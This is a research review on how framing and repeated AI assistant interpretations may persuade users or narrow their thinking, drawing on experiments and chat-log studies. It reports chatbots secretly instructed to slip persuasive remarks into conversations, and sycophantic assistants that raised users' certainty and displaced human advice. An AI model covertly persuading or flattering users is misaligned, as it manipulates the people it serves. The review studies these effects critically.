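In communication research, a news frame is the emphasis a story gives to some aspects of an issue over others. To measure its effect, researchers give similar people stories with opposite emphases and compare their opinions afterwards. *Getting real* (2011) reports an experiment of this kind with 625 people, in which the effects were still visible after two weeks.

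*Framing politics* (Lecheler, 2010) describes two ways repetition could strengthen such an effect. A message comes to mind easily just after someone reads it, but this advantage fades quickly. People also learn the message's arguments, which they forget more slowly, and each repetition restores some of what they have forgotten. Familiarity may add to this, because people tend to judge a statement as truer when they have encountered it before (the illusory truth effect). The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. The manager might therefore find "he is disengaged" more convincing in March partly because she has read it so often.

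The experiments only moderately support the idea that repetition strengthens persuasion. In *What a Difference a Day Makes?*, Lecheler and de Vreese tested 1,324 people and found that seeing the same frame again did not systematically strengthen its effect, although it could when the gap between exposures was short. An earlier draft, in Lecheler's thesis, made the stronger claim that the same experiment showed that repetition consolidates opinions.

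A smaller experiment repeated the frame more often. Lecheler, Keer and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Repetitive News Framing on Political Opinions over Time*, gave 296 Dutch people articles about a proposal to spend more on care for the elderly. Some people read one article, which stressed either the advantages or the disadvantages. Others read four different articles with the same slant, one each at the start, the next day, after one week and after two weeks. The table shows average support on a seven-point scale. At the two-week survey, people in the repeated groups had just read their fourth article.

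| Time of survey | One article: for / against | Gap | Four articles: for / against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.65 / 4.20 | 0.45 | 4.83 / 4.33 | 0.50 |
| Two weeks | 4.31 / 4.18 | 0.13 | 5.04 / 3.92 | 1.12 |
| Six weeks | 4.18 / 4.23 | −0.05 | 4.85 / 4.37 | 0.48 |

After the fourth article, the gap was about one standard deviation, more than twice as large as after the first. Four weeks later, it had shrunk to its size after the first article, whereas the effect of a single article had disappeared by then. Repetition therefore seems to have temporarily enlarged the effect and made it last longer. It significantly strengthened the effect only for articles against the proposal. Each group had fewer than 90 people, so these estimates are rough.

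Some people may be more susceptible to lasting effects than others. In *Getting real*, framing effects lasted longest among people with a moderate knowledge of politics. Lecheler and colleagues suggest that people who know little are easily swayed but don't retain the message, while people who know a lot can resist it. They report the same pattern in their own experiment, but their estimates don't support it. After six weeks, the estimated gap was similar for people with low (0.45), moderate (0.47) and high (0.48) knowledge. Only the moderate estimate was statistically significant, because it was more precise.

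Too much repetition may also irritate people. Lecheler and colleagues cite research on persuasion in which agreement began to fall after as few as three repetitions. They expect readers to tolerate more repetition in news, because news seems less intended to persuade. An assistant's reply to the manager's own question may seem even less intended to persuade than news does.

### When another explanation comes along

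Suppose that on Thursday a colleague offers the manager a different view, that the team member looks overworked. In Lecheler and de Vreese's experiment, when people saw competing frames at different times, the most recent one had the strongest influence. Lecheler describes a similar result from the political scientists Chong and Druckman, who retested people after three weeks. People who see two frames together tend to weigh them against each other, but people who see them weeks apart may follow the latest.

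The manager might therefore favor her colleague's explanation until Monday, then return to the assistant's. She would have heard both without comparing them. Comparing them in one sitting could help her more than hearing each in turn.

A person using an assistant may also avoid opposing frames. Lecheler and colleagues cite an experiment by Druckman and colleagues in which people who had seen one frame looked for more of the same, and later found opposing frames less persuasive. Someone who can choose what to ask an assistant has more opportunity to do this than someone reading articles sent by a researcher.

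### After one conversation with an AI

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, asked British adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. A 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points on average, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

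*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) includes a side experiment that followed people for twice as long. The researchers built their own chatbot service and paid people to discuss social media with it. The chatbot argued to half of the 4,423 participants that social media is good for mental health, and gave the other half a balanced account. In that week's survey, people who had heard the one-sided case were 0.168 standard deviations more favourable to social media. The difference was 0.101 three weeks later, then stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 for several weeks. By about nine weeks after the researchers removed the chatbot's instructions, it was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero.

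One belief outlasted the general opinion. For roughly eight weeks, people who had heard the one-sided case remained less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by about 0.1 standard deviations. This fits the theory in Baden and Lecheler's *Fleeting, Fading, or Far-Reaching?* (2012) that framing effects persist only if they lastingly change what a person knows. However, this was only one of five survey items, and Velez and colleagues had not preregistered this side experiment. If the same is true of the manager, she might forget how sure she felt in January but still remember as fact that he avoids meetings.

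The results from news and from AI look fairly similar when expressed as the share of the immediate effect that remained.

| What people read or discussed | Share of the immediate effect remaining |
|---|---|
| One news article | 29% after two weeks, none after six |
| Four news articles | 43% four weeks after the last one |
| One political conversation with GPT-4o | 36% to 42% after a month |
| Conversations about social media | 60% after three weeks, 16% after about nine |

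In these AI experiments, the researchers told the model to argue for a position, but nobody tells the manager's assistant to convince her of anything. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to her situation. In that experiment, 616 people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. In some conversations, the researchers assigned the model one of these views but didn't tell it to persuade anyone. People moved toward the assigned view. When the model had no assigned view, they still moved toward the pro-feminist side. An assistant that tends to favor disengagement as an explanation might likewise move the manager toward it without anyone intending that. Nearly all of the conversations contained sycophancy, but it was not associated with how much people's opinions changed.

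An assistant that agrees with a manager about her colleague may have less effect than one that disagrees. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* is a preprint on 1,968 people who talked with GPT-4 about issues such as housing and immigration. The researchers told the model to strengthen some people's stated views and weaken others'. People in the second group became less confident in their beliefs, and this lasted for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that the model could make people more confident. That lack of strengthening conflicts with the experiment in which brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain. The two studies used different instructions and topics, so it is hard to say which better predicts the effect on the manager.

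### Who moves during a conversation?

Measuring opinions only before and after a conversation could miss a good deal of change in between. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) looked at each turn. They recruited 266 people to consider topics such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Most debated a version of GPT-4o that took the opposite side, and the rest read a single statement of the opposing view.

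People's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale after a debate with the standard chatbot and by 0.75 points after reading the statement, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers asked the chatbot to rate its own position after the debate, its rating had changed more, by 1.19 points, or by 1.48 if it had received personal information about the user. The gap between user and chatbot roughly halved, mostly because the chatbot moved toward the user. Users noticed some of this convergence but underestimated it. This adds to the evidence that an assistant may drop an interpretation when the user pushes back.

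Both sides were also less likely to shift their stance later in the conversation. This may mean people settle on a view early, so the manager's first few messages matter more than her last. But only the longest debates contributed late turns, and people who debate for twenty turns may be unusually stubborn. A fair test would compare early and late turns within the same conversations.

### What would weekly repetition add up to?

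A simple calculation shows how effects that fade can still build up. Suppose each session pushes the manager's belief toward disengagement by an amount *a*, and a share *r* of any push remains a week later. After *n* weekly sessions, just before the next one begins, the total effect is

*a*(*r* + *r*² + … + *r*ⁿ) = *ar*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*).

If half of each push remains after a week, the total reaches 0.94*a* after four sessions and never exceeds *a*. If 80% remains, roughly the rate implied by 40% remaining after a month, the total reaches 2.4*a* after four sessions and 3.7*a* after twelve, levelling off at 4*a*. In both cases, the total grows most in the early weeks and then levels off, because the amount she loses each week approaches the amount she gains. Someone who compared her in the tenth and twelfth weeks would see almost no change and could wrongly conclude that the sessions had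 no effect.

The experiment on care for the elderly offers a rough check. The effect of one article fell to 29% in two weeks, which implies that about 54% remains after each week. Adding the effects of four articles, each reduced according to when people read it, predicts a gap of 0.50 × (1 + 0.54 + 0.32 + 0.29), or about 1.1 points, just after the last one. The observed gap was 1.12. But the same rate predicts a gap of only 0.1 four weeks later, when the observed gap was 0.48. Repetition may therefore slow the fading as well as increase the initial effect, as Lecheler's account of learning would suggest. The close match just after the last article could be luck, because the effect of one article after two weeks is very uncertain.

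The calculation also assumes that every session has the same effect. The manager's twelfth reading of the same interpretation may influence her much less than her second, and any evidence of her team member working with enthusiasm would counter that influence.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Velez and colleagues designed their main experiment to test whether a familiar chatbot could change people's views gradually, without their noticing. It is the closest persuasion research has come to the example of the manager's winter, and its design is a useful template for studying frame narrowing.

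The researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For the first four weeks, everyone used the same ordinary chatbot so that they would get used to it and come to trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. The control group of 1,106 people kept the ordinary chatbot. A second group of 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The remaining 1,422 people received a chatbot with secret instructions about universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.

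The researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against whatever view of basic income the person already held. It was to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject like jobs, taxes or poverty. The researchers chose basic income partly because few people have firm views on it and partly because it relates to many everyday subjects.

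Even so, basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned it to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and some of these mentions were too balanced to count as arguments for the assigned side. Excluding these, 44% of the group had at least one persuasive conversation, and those people averaged fewer than three.

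At the end, the covert group had moved 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the chatbot argued. The 95% confidence interval ran from zero to 0.069, so the true effect may be almost nothing. A single open conversation moved people about ten times as much, by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a ballot proposal for payments of $1,500 a month, the covert shift would correspond to about 1 percentage point and the open shift to about 21.

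Rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of 0.068 among people who had a persuasive conversation because of the covert instructions, which is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

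Some of the covert effect may have faded before the final survey. The estimated effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had included an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous week. This looks like forgetting over days, but people who had talked about money or jobs the day before may have differed from the others in many ways.

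Surveys in seven of the weeks showed no sign that the effect was growing, with estimates ranging from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations and none significant. This is good evidence that occasional covert remarks don't accumulate into a large change within two months. We can learn little from it about repetition, because hardly anyone had many persuasive conversations. The average person in the covert group had 1.2 in eight weeks.

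The researchers also checked whether people with more exposure changed more. They used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would arise. The third with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but they were no more persuaded. If every persuasive conversation had the same small effect, the extra one would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this comparison to detect.

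### Why the manager's case differs

The manager raises the same subject every week and asks for the assistant's interpretation. Over twelve Mondays she receives twelve interpretations, often several paragraphs long, whereas most people in the covert group received a few sentences about basic income or none. We therefore can't infer much about her from the figure of 0.034. The figure of 0.36 doesn't apply to her either, because it came from a chatbot instructed to change people's minds and describes opinions minutes after the conversation. Because the covert effect was so small, Velez and colleagues cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of the larger shift lasted.

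The covert group in the experiment also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly more intent on persuading them (by 0.13), and they were less willing to keep using it. The manager has less reason to be suspicious, because she asked for an explanation of her team member's behaviour.

A person's thinking may even broaden as their opinion changes. The chatbot in the main experiment always argued against the person's existing view. Someone who began as a firm supporter of basic income and ended up unsure may have learned new objections. They would count as persuaded even though they were considering more possibilities than before. Conversely, the manager could stop considering illness without changing her opinion about disengagement.

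The rate at which persuasion fades may also be a poor guide to how quickly people return to explanations they have stopped considering. An opinion can gradually revert as a person forgets the arguments that changed it. But forgetting why the assistant blamed disengagement wouldn't by itself remind the manager that her team member might be ill.

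## What have studies that followed AI users for weeks found?

A few experiments have followed people for one to eight weeks as they used an AI assistant or went without one. None asked participants which explanations they were considering for a problem. The eight-week persuasion experiment recorded opinions, and most of the others recorded accuracy or people's social lives. One came closest to measuring breadth by counting how many kinds of ideas each person had, and it found no lasting decline in that number.

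### Five days with ChatGPT, then none

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment of this kind, reported in *When ChatGPT is gone*, with 61 students at one university. On each of seven days, the students spent three minutes listing creative uses for an everyday object, such as a brick, and worked on a product problem, such as thinking of new functions for VR glasses. On days two through six, 31 randomly chosen students used ChatGPT and the other 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on days one and seven, and again about a month later, when they listed uses for a sponge. The paper reports no dropouts.

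For the lists of uses, the researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the students' answers were. They also counted how many categories each student's ideas fell into. The table shows the average for the group that worked alone throughout, then for the ChatGPT group.

| Day | Did the ChatGPT group have it? | Similarity of answers | Categories per student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.36 / 0.35 | 5.9 / 6.8 |
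| 6 | Yes | 0.38 / 0.53 | 5.6 / 8.7 |
| 7 | No | 0.33 / 0.36 | 5.8 / 5.7 |
| 30 | No | 0.33 / 0.39 | 4.3 / 5.4 |

With ChatGPT, each student covered more categories, but the students' answers became more alike. When they worked without it, the extra categories disappeared at once, but some of the similarity remained a month later. These results show homogenisation without a clear loss of breadth. The ChatGPT group covered about one category fewer on day 7 than on day 1, while the other group hardly changed. But the ChatGPT group was ahead again by day 30, so the fall on day 7 was probably noise.

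There are reasons to doubt the finding of lasting similarity. The gap between the groups was larger on day 30 (0.06) than on day 7 (0.03), which is odd for an effect that should fade, and the day 30 figure comes from one task about one object. Thirty-one students make 465 pairs of answers, so a few students with very common ideas could noticeably raise the average. Former ChatGPT users also shared more identical strings of text on day 30, so some of the similarity may be in wording. The paper's tables are inconsistent about how novel the ideas were that day. In one, the groups have nearly equal scores, and in another, the former ChatGPT users score significantly higher.

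Later work gives more support to the finding that AI use makes people's output more alike than to the finding that the effect lasts after they stop. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, a conference paper by de Rooij and Biskjaer, pools 19 studies and puts the average homogenisation effect at 0.33 standard deviations. That figure is for AI use in general, so it doesn't show whether the effect lasts a month after people stop.

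The count of categories is a reasonable proxy for breadth, though once again in brainstorming and not in diagnosis.

### A month of judging the news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested whether talking to a chatbot teaches people to spot false news by themselves. They held three sessions, two weeks apart. In each, participants judged whether four news headlines with pictures were real or fabricated. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for the correct answer, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67.

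With the chatbot's help, participants' accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points, but their accuracy without it didn't improve. At the start of the last session, before any help, they were 6.8 points less accurate than at the start of the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the new items at the end of a session, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the fourth week than at the beginning of the study, a statistically significant drop that came almost entirely from fabricated items.

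The study is good evidence that people learned little, but weaker evidence that they lost a skill. The clear fall appeared only at the end of sessions, when people may have been tired or just grown used to help. No group did the same task without a chatbot, so the items in the last session may have been harder.

Agreement with the chatbot, measured by searching the conversations for phrases such as "you're right" and "that makes sense", also grew over the month. The paper's main text gives the starting level as 20.9%, while a figure caption and the discussion give 23.0%. All three give 28.5% for the last session, so the rise was either 7.6 or 5.5 points. These phrases could reflect politeness as much as conviction. The agreement may also have been sensible, because the researchers had already removed the items their system misjudged, so participants were learning to trust a source that was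 usually right. Nobody has similarly checked the assistant's reading of the manager's team member.

Rani and colleagues also sorted participants by how their attitudes changed, including 12% who grew more sceptical of the AI and 21% who became dependent on it. They illustrate both groups with the same participant's remark about having been "fairly passive", so these percentages deserve little weight. More usefully, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to do better on fabricated items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though not while they were talking to it. Asking guiding questions was one of many strategies the researchers compared, but the result fits what Maier and colleagues found with a model that asked questions.

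This study did not measure the range of explanations participants considered, or a useful proxy for it. Each judgement had only two possible answers, real or fabricated, and both were always on the screen, so participants could not forget either one.

### Three weeks of personal advice

The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* was closer to the manager's situation, because people talked about personal matters such as relationships and careers. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose their topics from a list of 16, most of which involved a questionable plan, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, so that uncritical agreement could do some harm.

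The analysis covered 1,364 people. Among those with an assistant, 15.7% did not complete all 12 conversations. The group without an assistant only had to complete two surveys, and 10% missed one of them.

The main effects were social. People with the sycophantic assistant became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral assistant, by 0.20 standard deviations. Two other outcomes relate only loosely to the range of explanations a person considers. Intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one may be wrong, was practically the same with the sycophantic and neutral assistants. People also rated, after each conversation, how certain they were of their own perspective. Those with the sycophantic assistant were more certain than those with the challenging one, but not significantly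 more certain than those with the neutral one. Certainty did not rise over the three weeks.

Three weeks should have been long enough to show some sign of agreement steadily making people surer of themselves, if it does. But participants could pick a new topic each time, and the assistants kept no memory of earlier conversations, so certainty about any one problem had less chance to build up than it might for someone who asks about the same colleague every week. A person can also score high on humility and still have only one explanation in mind.

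The researchers ran another experiment that came closer to measuring explanations. They had 1,099 people discuss conflict scenarios with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, then measured how much they blamed the other person and how well they took that person's perspective. The sycophantic assistant did not increase blame or worsen perspective-taking. This is mildly reassuring for the manager, since disengagement is an explanation that blames her team member, but the experiment covered only a single conversation.

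An assistant could also narrow someone's explanations indirectly, by replacing conversations with people who would have offered different ones. In another experiment in the same paper, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an assistant. Those who had the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). The manager might then never have lunch with the friend who would have asked whether her team member is ill. In the three-week trial, however, people with the sycophantic assistant spent as much time with others as people with the neutral one did.

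### Two weeks without an assistant

In most of these experiments, the researchers gave people an unfamiliar chatbot, but the unfamiliarity may matter less after a few weeks. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 users of AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks, and 76% stayed to the end. From the third week, participants' impressions of the new chatbot began to converge on their impressions of their own companions. This only weakly suggests that a researcher's chatbot can stand in for one that people already use, because the study measured impressions and attachment, not how people reason.

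Researchers can instead take away the assistant people already use. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 625 Americans who had used ChatGPT for at least a month and spent at least 15 minutes a day on it. They randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI web addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

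After two weeks, the first group was slightly less lonely than the second (by 0.10 standard deviations) and was seeing more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later, when everyone was free to use AI again. About 8% of the people in the 14-day group who described changes in their social lives said they had turned to others for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical purposes, so even an assistant used only for work may displace other people's views.

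The study did not measure breadth, but its design suits this question well. The manager has been consulting her assistant since January, and an experiment that introduces people to a chatbot can't show what months of use have already done. A deactivation experiment can compare established users who keep their assistant with similar users who lose it. If those who stopped could name more explanations unaided after two weeks than those who continued, that would be evidence that continued use reduces breadth. Zhao and colleagues also point out that this design doesn't require people who have never used AI, who are becoming hard to recruit.

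Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because the assistant might never have narrowed anyone's thinking, or it might have done so and two weeks were too short for a recovery. A rise in breadth would also be ambiguous, because people who stop using AI talk to friends more, and the friends may supply the extra explanations. That would still be an effect of the assistant, but a different one from fixation.

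The experiment also had considerable practical problems. Only 74% of the one-day group completed the final survey, compared with 86% of the 14-day group, perhaps because people who gave up AI for two weeks could earn an $80 bonus and the others less than $6. If the people who left each group had on average one more hypothesis in mind than those who stayed, the survey would show a difference of about 0.12 hypotheses between the groups even if giving up AI had no effect. Among those who finished, 19% of the 14-day group broke the rules at least once. The experiment included only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who depend on it most.

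### Minutes after losing access

Single-session trials can't show slow change, but they can test people alone after a period of help, as an unaided probe must. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three such trials with 1,222 people in total. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, some with an assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. People who had used the assistant solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who never had it. They also skipped more of them (20% compared with 11%), although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

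Part of that gap arose because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone but only 6 of the 191 with an assistant, who could copy its answers. In the second trial, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which was still significant, but the difference in skipping was not. In the third trial, which tested reading comprehension, people who had lost the assistant answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others.

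These results may reflect missed practice more than damage, because the people without an assistant had just worked through the earlier problems themselves before they reached the final ones. In the second trial, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% among those who said they had asked for hints. People chose how to use the assistant, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores on the first test were similar.

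None of this measured the range of explanations people consider, because a fraction problem has one right answer. The skipping is more relevant than the scores because, in the HyGene model of diagnosis, a person stops looking for further hypotheses after enough failed attempts. Someone who has become quicker to give up would therefore find fewer hypotheses. Nobody has tested whether using an assistant makes people give up sooner when they search for explanations.

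Among trials that tested people after taking the AI away, the first experiment in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* comes closest to measuring the range of ideas a person considers. In it, 460 people thought of unusual uses for objects such as a tyre. During three two-minute rounds, some saw seven ideas from a language model, others saw seven general strategies, and the rest saw nothing. They then played a computer game for a minute and worked on a new object alone. On that object, the people who had seen strategies still gave less varied ideas than those who had seen nothing, and the people who had seen ideas did not differ significantly in variety from either group.

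This matters because the manager's assistant gives her a ready-made idea rather than a strategy for finding her own. In the final round, all three groups also listed about the same number of uses. The study measured variety as the typical distance between the embeddings of a person's ideas, which can miss a change in the number of distinct ideas. The final object was always new, so the experiment tested whether a habit of thinking carries over, not whether seeing one answer keeps a person from thinking of others to the same question.

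People can also do worse on their own after receiving help that leaves the thinking to them. In that paper's second experiment, 640 people looked for a word that links three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". When they later worked alone, those who had received guidance but no answers from a model had a solve rate 10.6 percentage points lower than those who had received no help.

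### How close the studies came to breadth

The table covers the experiments in this section, with the single-session trials in the last two rows.

| Study | People and length | Compared with | Lost before the end | Main result | Breadth? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity with ChatGPT | 61 students, 7 days and a follow-up on day 30 | Working alone | None reported | Answers stayed more alike across people | Proxy (categories per person), no lasting fall |
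| Judging the news | 67 analysed, 4 weeks | Participants' own earlier scores | 27% left, 10% excluded | More agreement with the AI, no gain in unaided skill | Neither |
| Personal advice | 1,364 analysed, 3 weeks | Other assistant styles, or none | 15.7% with AI, 10% without | Lower social satisfaction with the sycophantic assistant | Loose proxies (certainty, humility), no difference from neutral |
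| Companion users | 110 people, 4 weeks | Views of their own companions | 24% | Impressions of a new chatbot converged on these | Neither |
| Giving up AI | 625 people, 2 weeks and a follow-up 2 weeks later | Giving it up for one day | 14% (two weeks), 26% (one day) | Less loneliness | Neither |
| Fractions and reading | 1,058 analysed, about 15 minutes | No AI | 13% excluded | Fewer problems solved alone | Neither |
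| Unusual uses | 460 people, about 12 minutes | No AI | Not reported | Less original ideas after seeing strategies | Proxy (variety within a person's ideas), lower only after strategies |

Both of the better proxies come from brainstorming tasks, where no evidence counts for or against an idea, so the studies that used them could not separate warranted narrowing from harmful narrowing. The studies in which people made judgements recorded a single answer, or how people felt about their views.

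The larger gap is that no study lasting for weeks had participants return to the same question several times, get much the same interpretation each time, and then list the possible explanations alone. Participants instead moved on to new objects or news items, could change topics, or went without AI. The manager returns to the same question and gets much the same interpretation every week, but no researcher has asked someone like her to list the explanations alone. Studies of chat logs can follow people who return to one problem for months, but the logs contain only what people typed while they had the assistant available.

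## What can chat logs reveal about narrowing?

The manager's chat history from January to March contains every message she typed and every interpretation she received. Logs like hers cover months of ordinary use, and researchers can study thousands of them without asking users questions that might change their thinking. So far, studies of such logs have mostly measured the range of people's topics, purposes and phrasing, with conflicting results. None of these studies counted the explanations a person considered for one problem.

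### When a model learns from its users

*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu and colleagues, models a feedback loop in which users get their own beliefs back from an AI and mistake them for independent information. This loop can arise because developers train AI systems on what people say. In the mathematical version, one AI system and *N* − 1 users estimate the same unknown number, and everyone takes a new, noisy measurement in each round. The AI weights each user's belief by λ₁, and each user weights the AI's belief by λ₂. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated certainty in full.

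Suppose one user's certainty rises by one unit. The AI's certainty then rises by λ₁ units, and when it announces its new belief, each user's certainty rises by λ₁λ₂ units. Across all users, the original one-unit rise has produced a further rise of (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. If that is more than one, the feedback grows every round until it outweighs the new measurements, and everyone becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, this happens whenever λ₁ and λ₂ both exceed 0.1.

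The threshold is much harder to reach with one user. If the manager were the only user of an assistant that remembered her views, the product of the two weights would have to exceed one, so at least one of them would have to treat the other's belief as more certain than the other claimed. The loop is therefore mainly a theory of how a population comes to agree, which is closer to homogenisation than to frame narrowing.

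### Breaks in the trend at model updates

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. The data covered about 838,000 conversations from 167,000 users over a year.

A language model extracted 5.4 million concepts from the conversations, and software arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts at the tips and broader clusters nearer the root. Two closely related concepts share a small cluster, while unrelated ones meet only at the root. If the tree holds *M* concepts, and the smallest cluster that contains both members of a pair holds *m*, lineage diversity is

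*D* = 1 − log(average of *M*/*m* over all pairs) / log *M*.

In a tree of 16 concepts, "boredom" and "motivation" might share a cluster of four and meet "illness" only at the root. In January, the manager mentions all three. *M*/*m* is 16/4 = 4 for boredom and motivation, and 16/16 = 1 for each of the other two pairs. The average is 2, so her diversity is 1 − log 2/log 16, or 0.75. If she mentions only boredom and motivation in March, her diversity falls to 0.5.

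Unlike the entropy of a list of concepts, this measure accounts for how closely related boredom and motivation are. But a person can mention a concept without proposing it as an explanation. "He isn't ill" would still count as a mention of illness, and her score would probably rise if she also asked for a soup recipe.

The main analysis used the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion. Qiu and colleagues examined three dates on which the website switched to a new version of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and tested whether the trend in diversity changed abruptly at each one. Most other influences change gradually, so an abrupt change is some evidence that the switch caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three dates, though other measures gave mixed results for one of them. Over the whole period, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages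 to GPT-3.5.

These trends pooled everyone's messages, so they could have changed because different people started using the site. The researchers therefore also analyzed the most active 1% of users, allowing for lasting differences between individuals. The estimated effect of an update was negative on all six versions of the measure but statistically significant on only two. On the main measure, which covered 181 users, it narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.07). Because the six versions overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent results would be.

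Even a clear fall wouldn't confirm the feedback loop, because a new version might answer differently for reasons unrelated to what it learned from users. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

An exploratory analysis in the appendix tested whether individuals' conversations became less diverse as they used the model more, which is closer to frame narrowing. Diversity tended to fall with use among the heaviest users and to rise among lighter ones. The rise may not mean that anyone had begun to consider more explanations, because people who got little from the model probably left, and those who stayed may have been discovering new uses for it.

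### How quickly habits form

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) uses WildChat to study how people word their requests. It follows 7,955 users who had at least four sessions each, and separates the first message of each session into phrasing and content. In "Please write a Python program", for example, "please" is phrasing and the program is the content.

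They converted each part into an embedding and calculated two distances. The first, Variation, is the distance from a new message to the most similar message in any of the user's earlier sessions. The second, Recency, is the average distance from the new message to the user's last 1, 3 or 5 sessions.

Suppose the manager uses phrasing A in her first session, B in her second, and C in the next three. Her phrasing changes from one session to the next twice and then stays the same, so Recency falls. To check that such a fall depends on session order, Zhu and colleagues shuffled each user's sessions dozens of times and repeated the calculation. In a shuffled order such as C, A, C, B, C, her phrasing never settles. In the real order, users' phrasing and content grew closer to those of their recent sessions over time, but in the shuffled orders this closeness hardly changed. The shuffled data came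 from the same people, so repetitive users staying longer can't explain the result.

The researchers also counted how many types of request and phrasing each person had used. Their fitted curves imply that the average long-term user had tried about four types of request and two types of phrasing after five sessions, and about 14 types of request and 3.5 types of phrasing after 20. People therefore settled on a few types of phrasing within about five sessions but kept making new types of request.

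This levelling-off is weak evidence of habit by itself. Someone choosing at random from the same four phrasings would have used about three after five sessions and all four after 20. Variation also tends to fall as sessions accumulate, because there are more earlier messages for a new one to resemble. The shuffle test is better evidence, because random choices would show no trend in Recency.

Settled phrasing may matter little for the manager. If she types "Please tell me why he has stopped caring", her assumption about him is in the content of the request rather than in habitual wording like "please". The growing number of request types doesn't show that her thinking is broad either, because she could bring the assistant a new task every day and still consider only one explanation for her team member's behaviour. The dataset also left out direct requests for information, so it might have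 excluded some of her questions.

Different users' phrasing did not converge. The average distance between users stayed around 0.156, compared with 0.08 to 0.11 between one user's consecutive sessions. Individuals can therefore become more repetitive without becoming more like one another.

A new model seemed to disrupt these habits. Among 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, phrasing in the first few GPT-4 sessions differed more from their last GPT-3.5 sessions than those last sessions differed from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as renewed exploration, but someone who switched from one fixed phrasing to another would produce the same result. The finding doesn't contradict the fall in diversity that Qiu and colleagues found at updates, because they measured concepts rather than phrasing. The updates they studied also applied to everyone on the website, whereas these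 246 people chose to try a different model.

### Do people use assistants for fewer things over time?

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. They excluded anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so most of these users were probably new to it. A language model assigned each conversation one of nine purposes, such as summarising a text or looking up a fact, and one of 30 subject areas. The researchers then divided each person's active days into four equal parts. Between the first and last parts, the number of distinct purposes and subject areas fell by roughly 10% to 30% among both light and heavy users.

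This may be a sensible change, since a person who tries the image generator once and dislikes it has a good reason not to go back. The count also doesn't correct for the number of conversations in each part, so people who asked less each day would appear to have narrowed.

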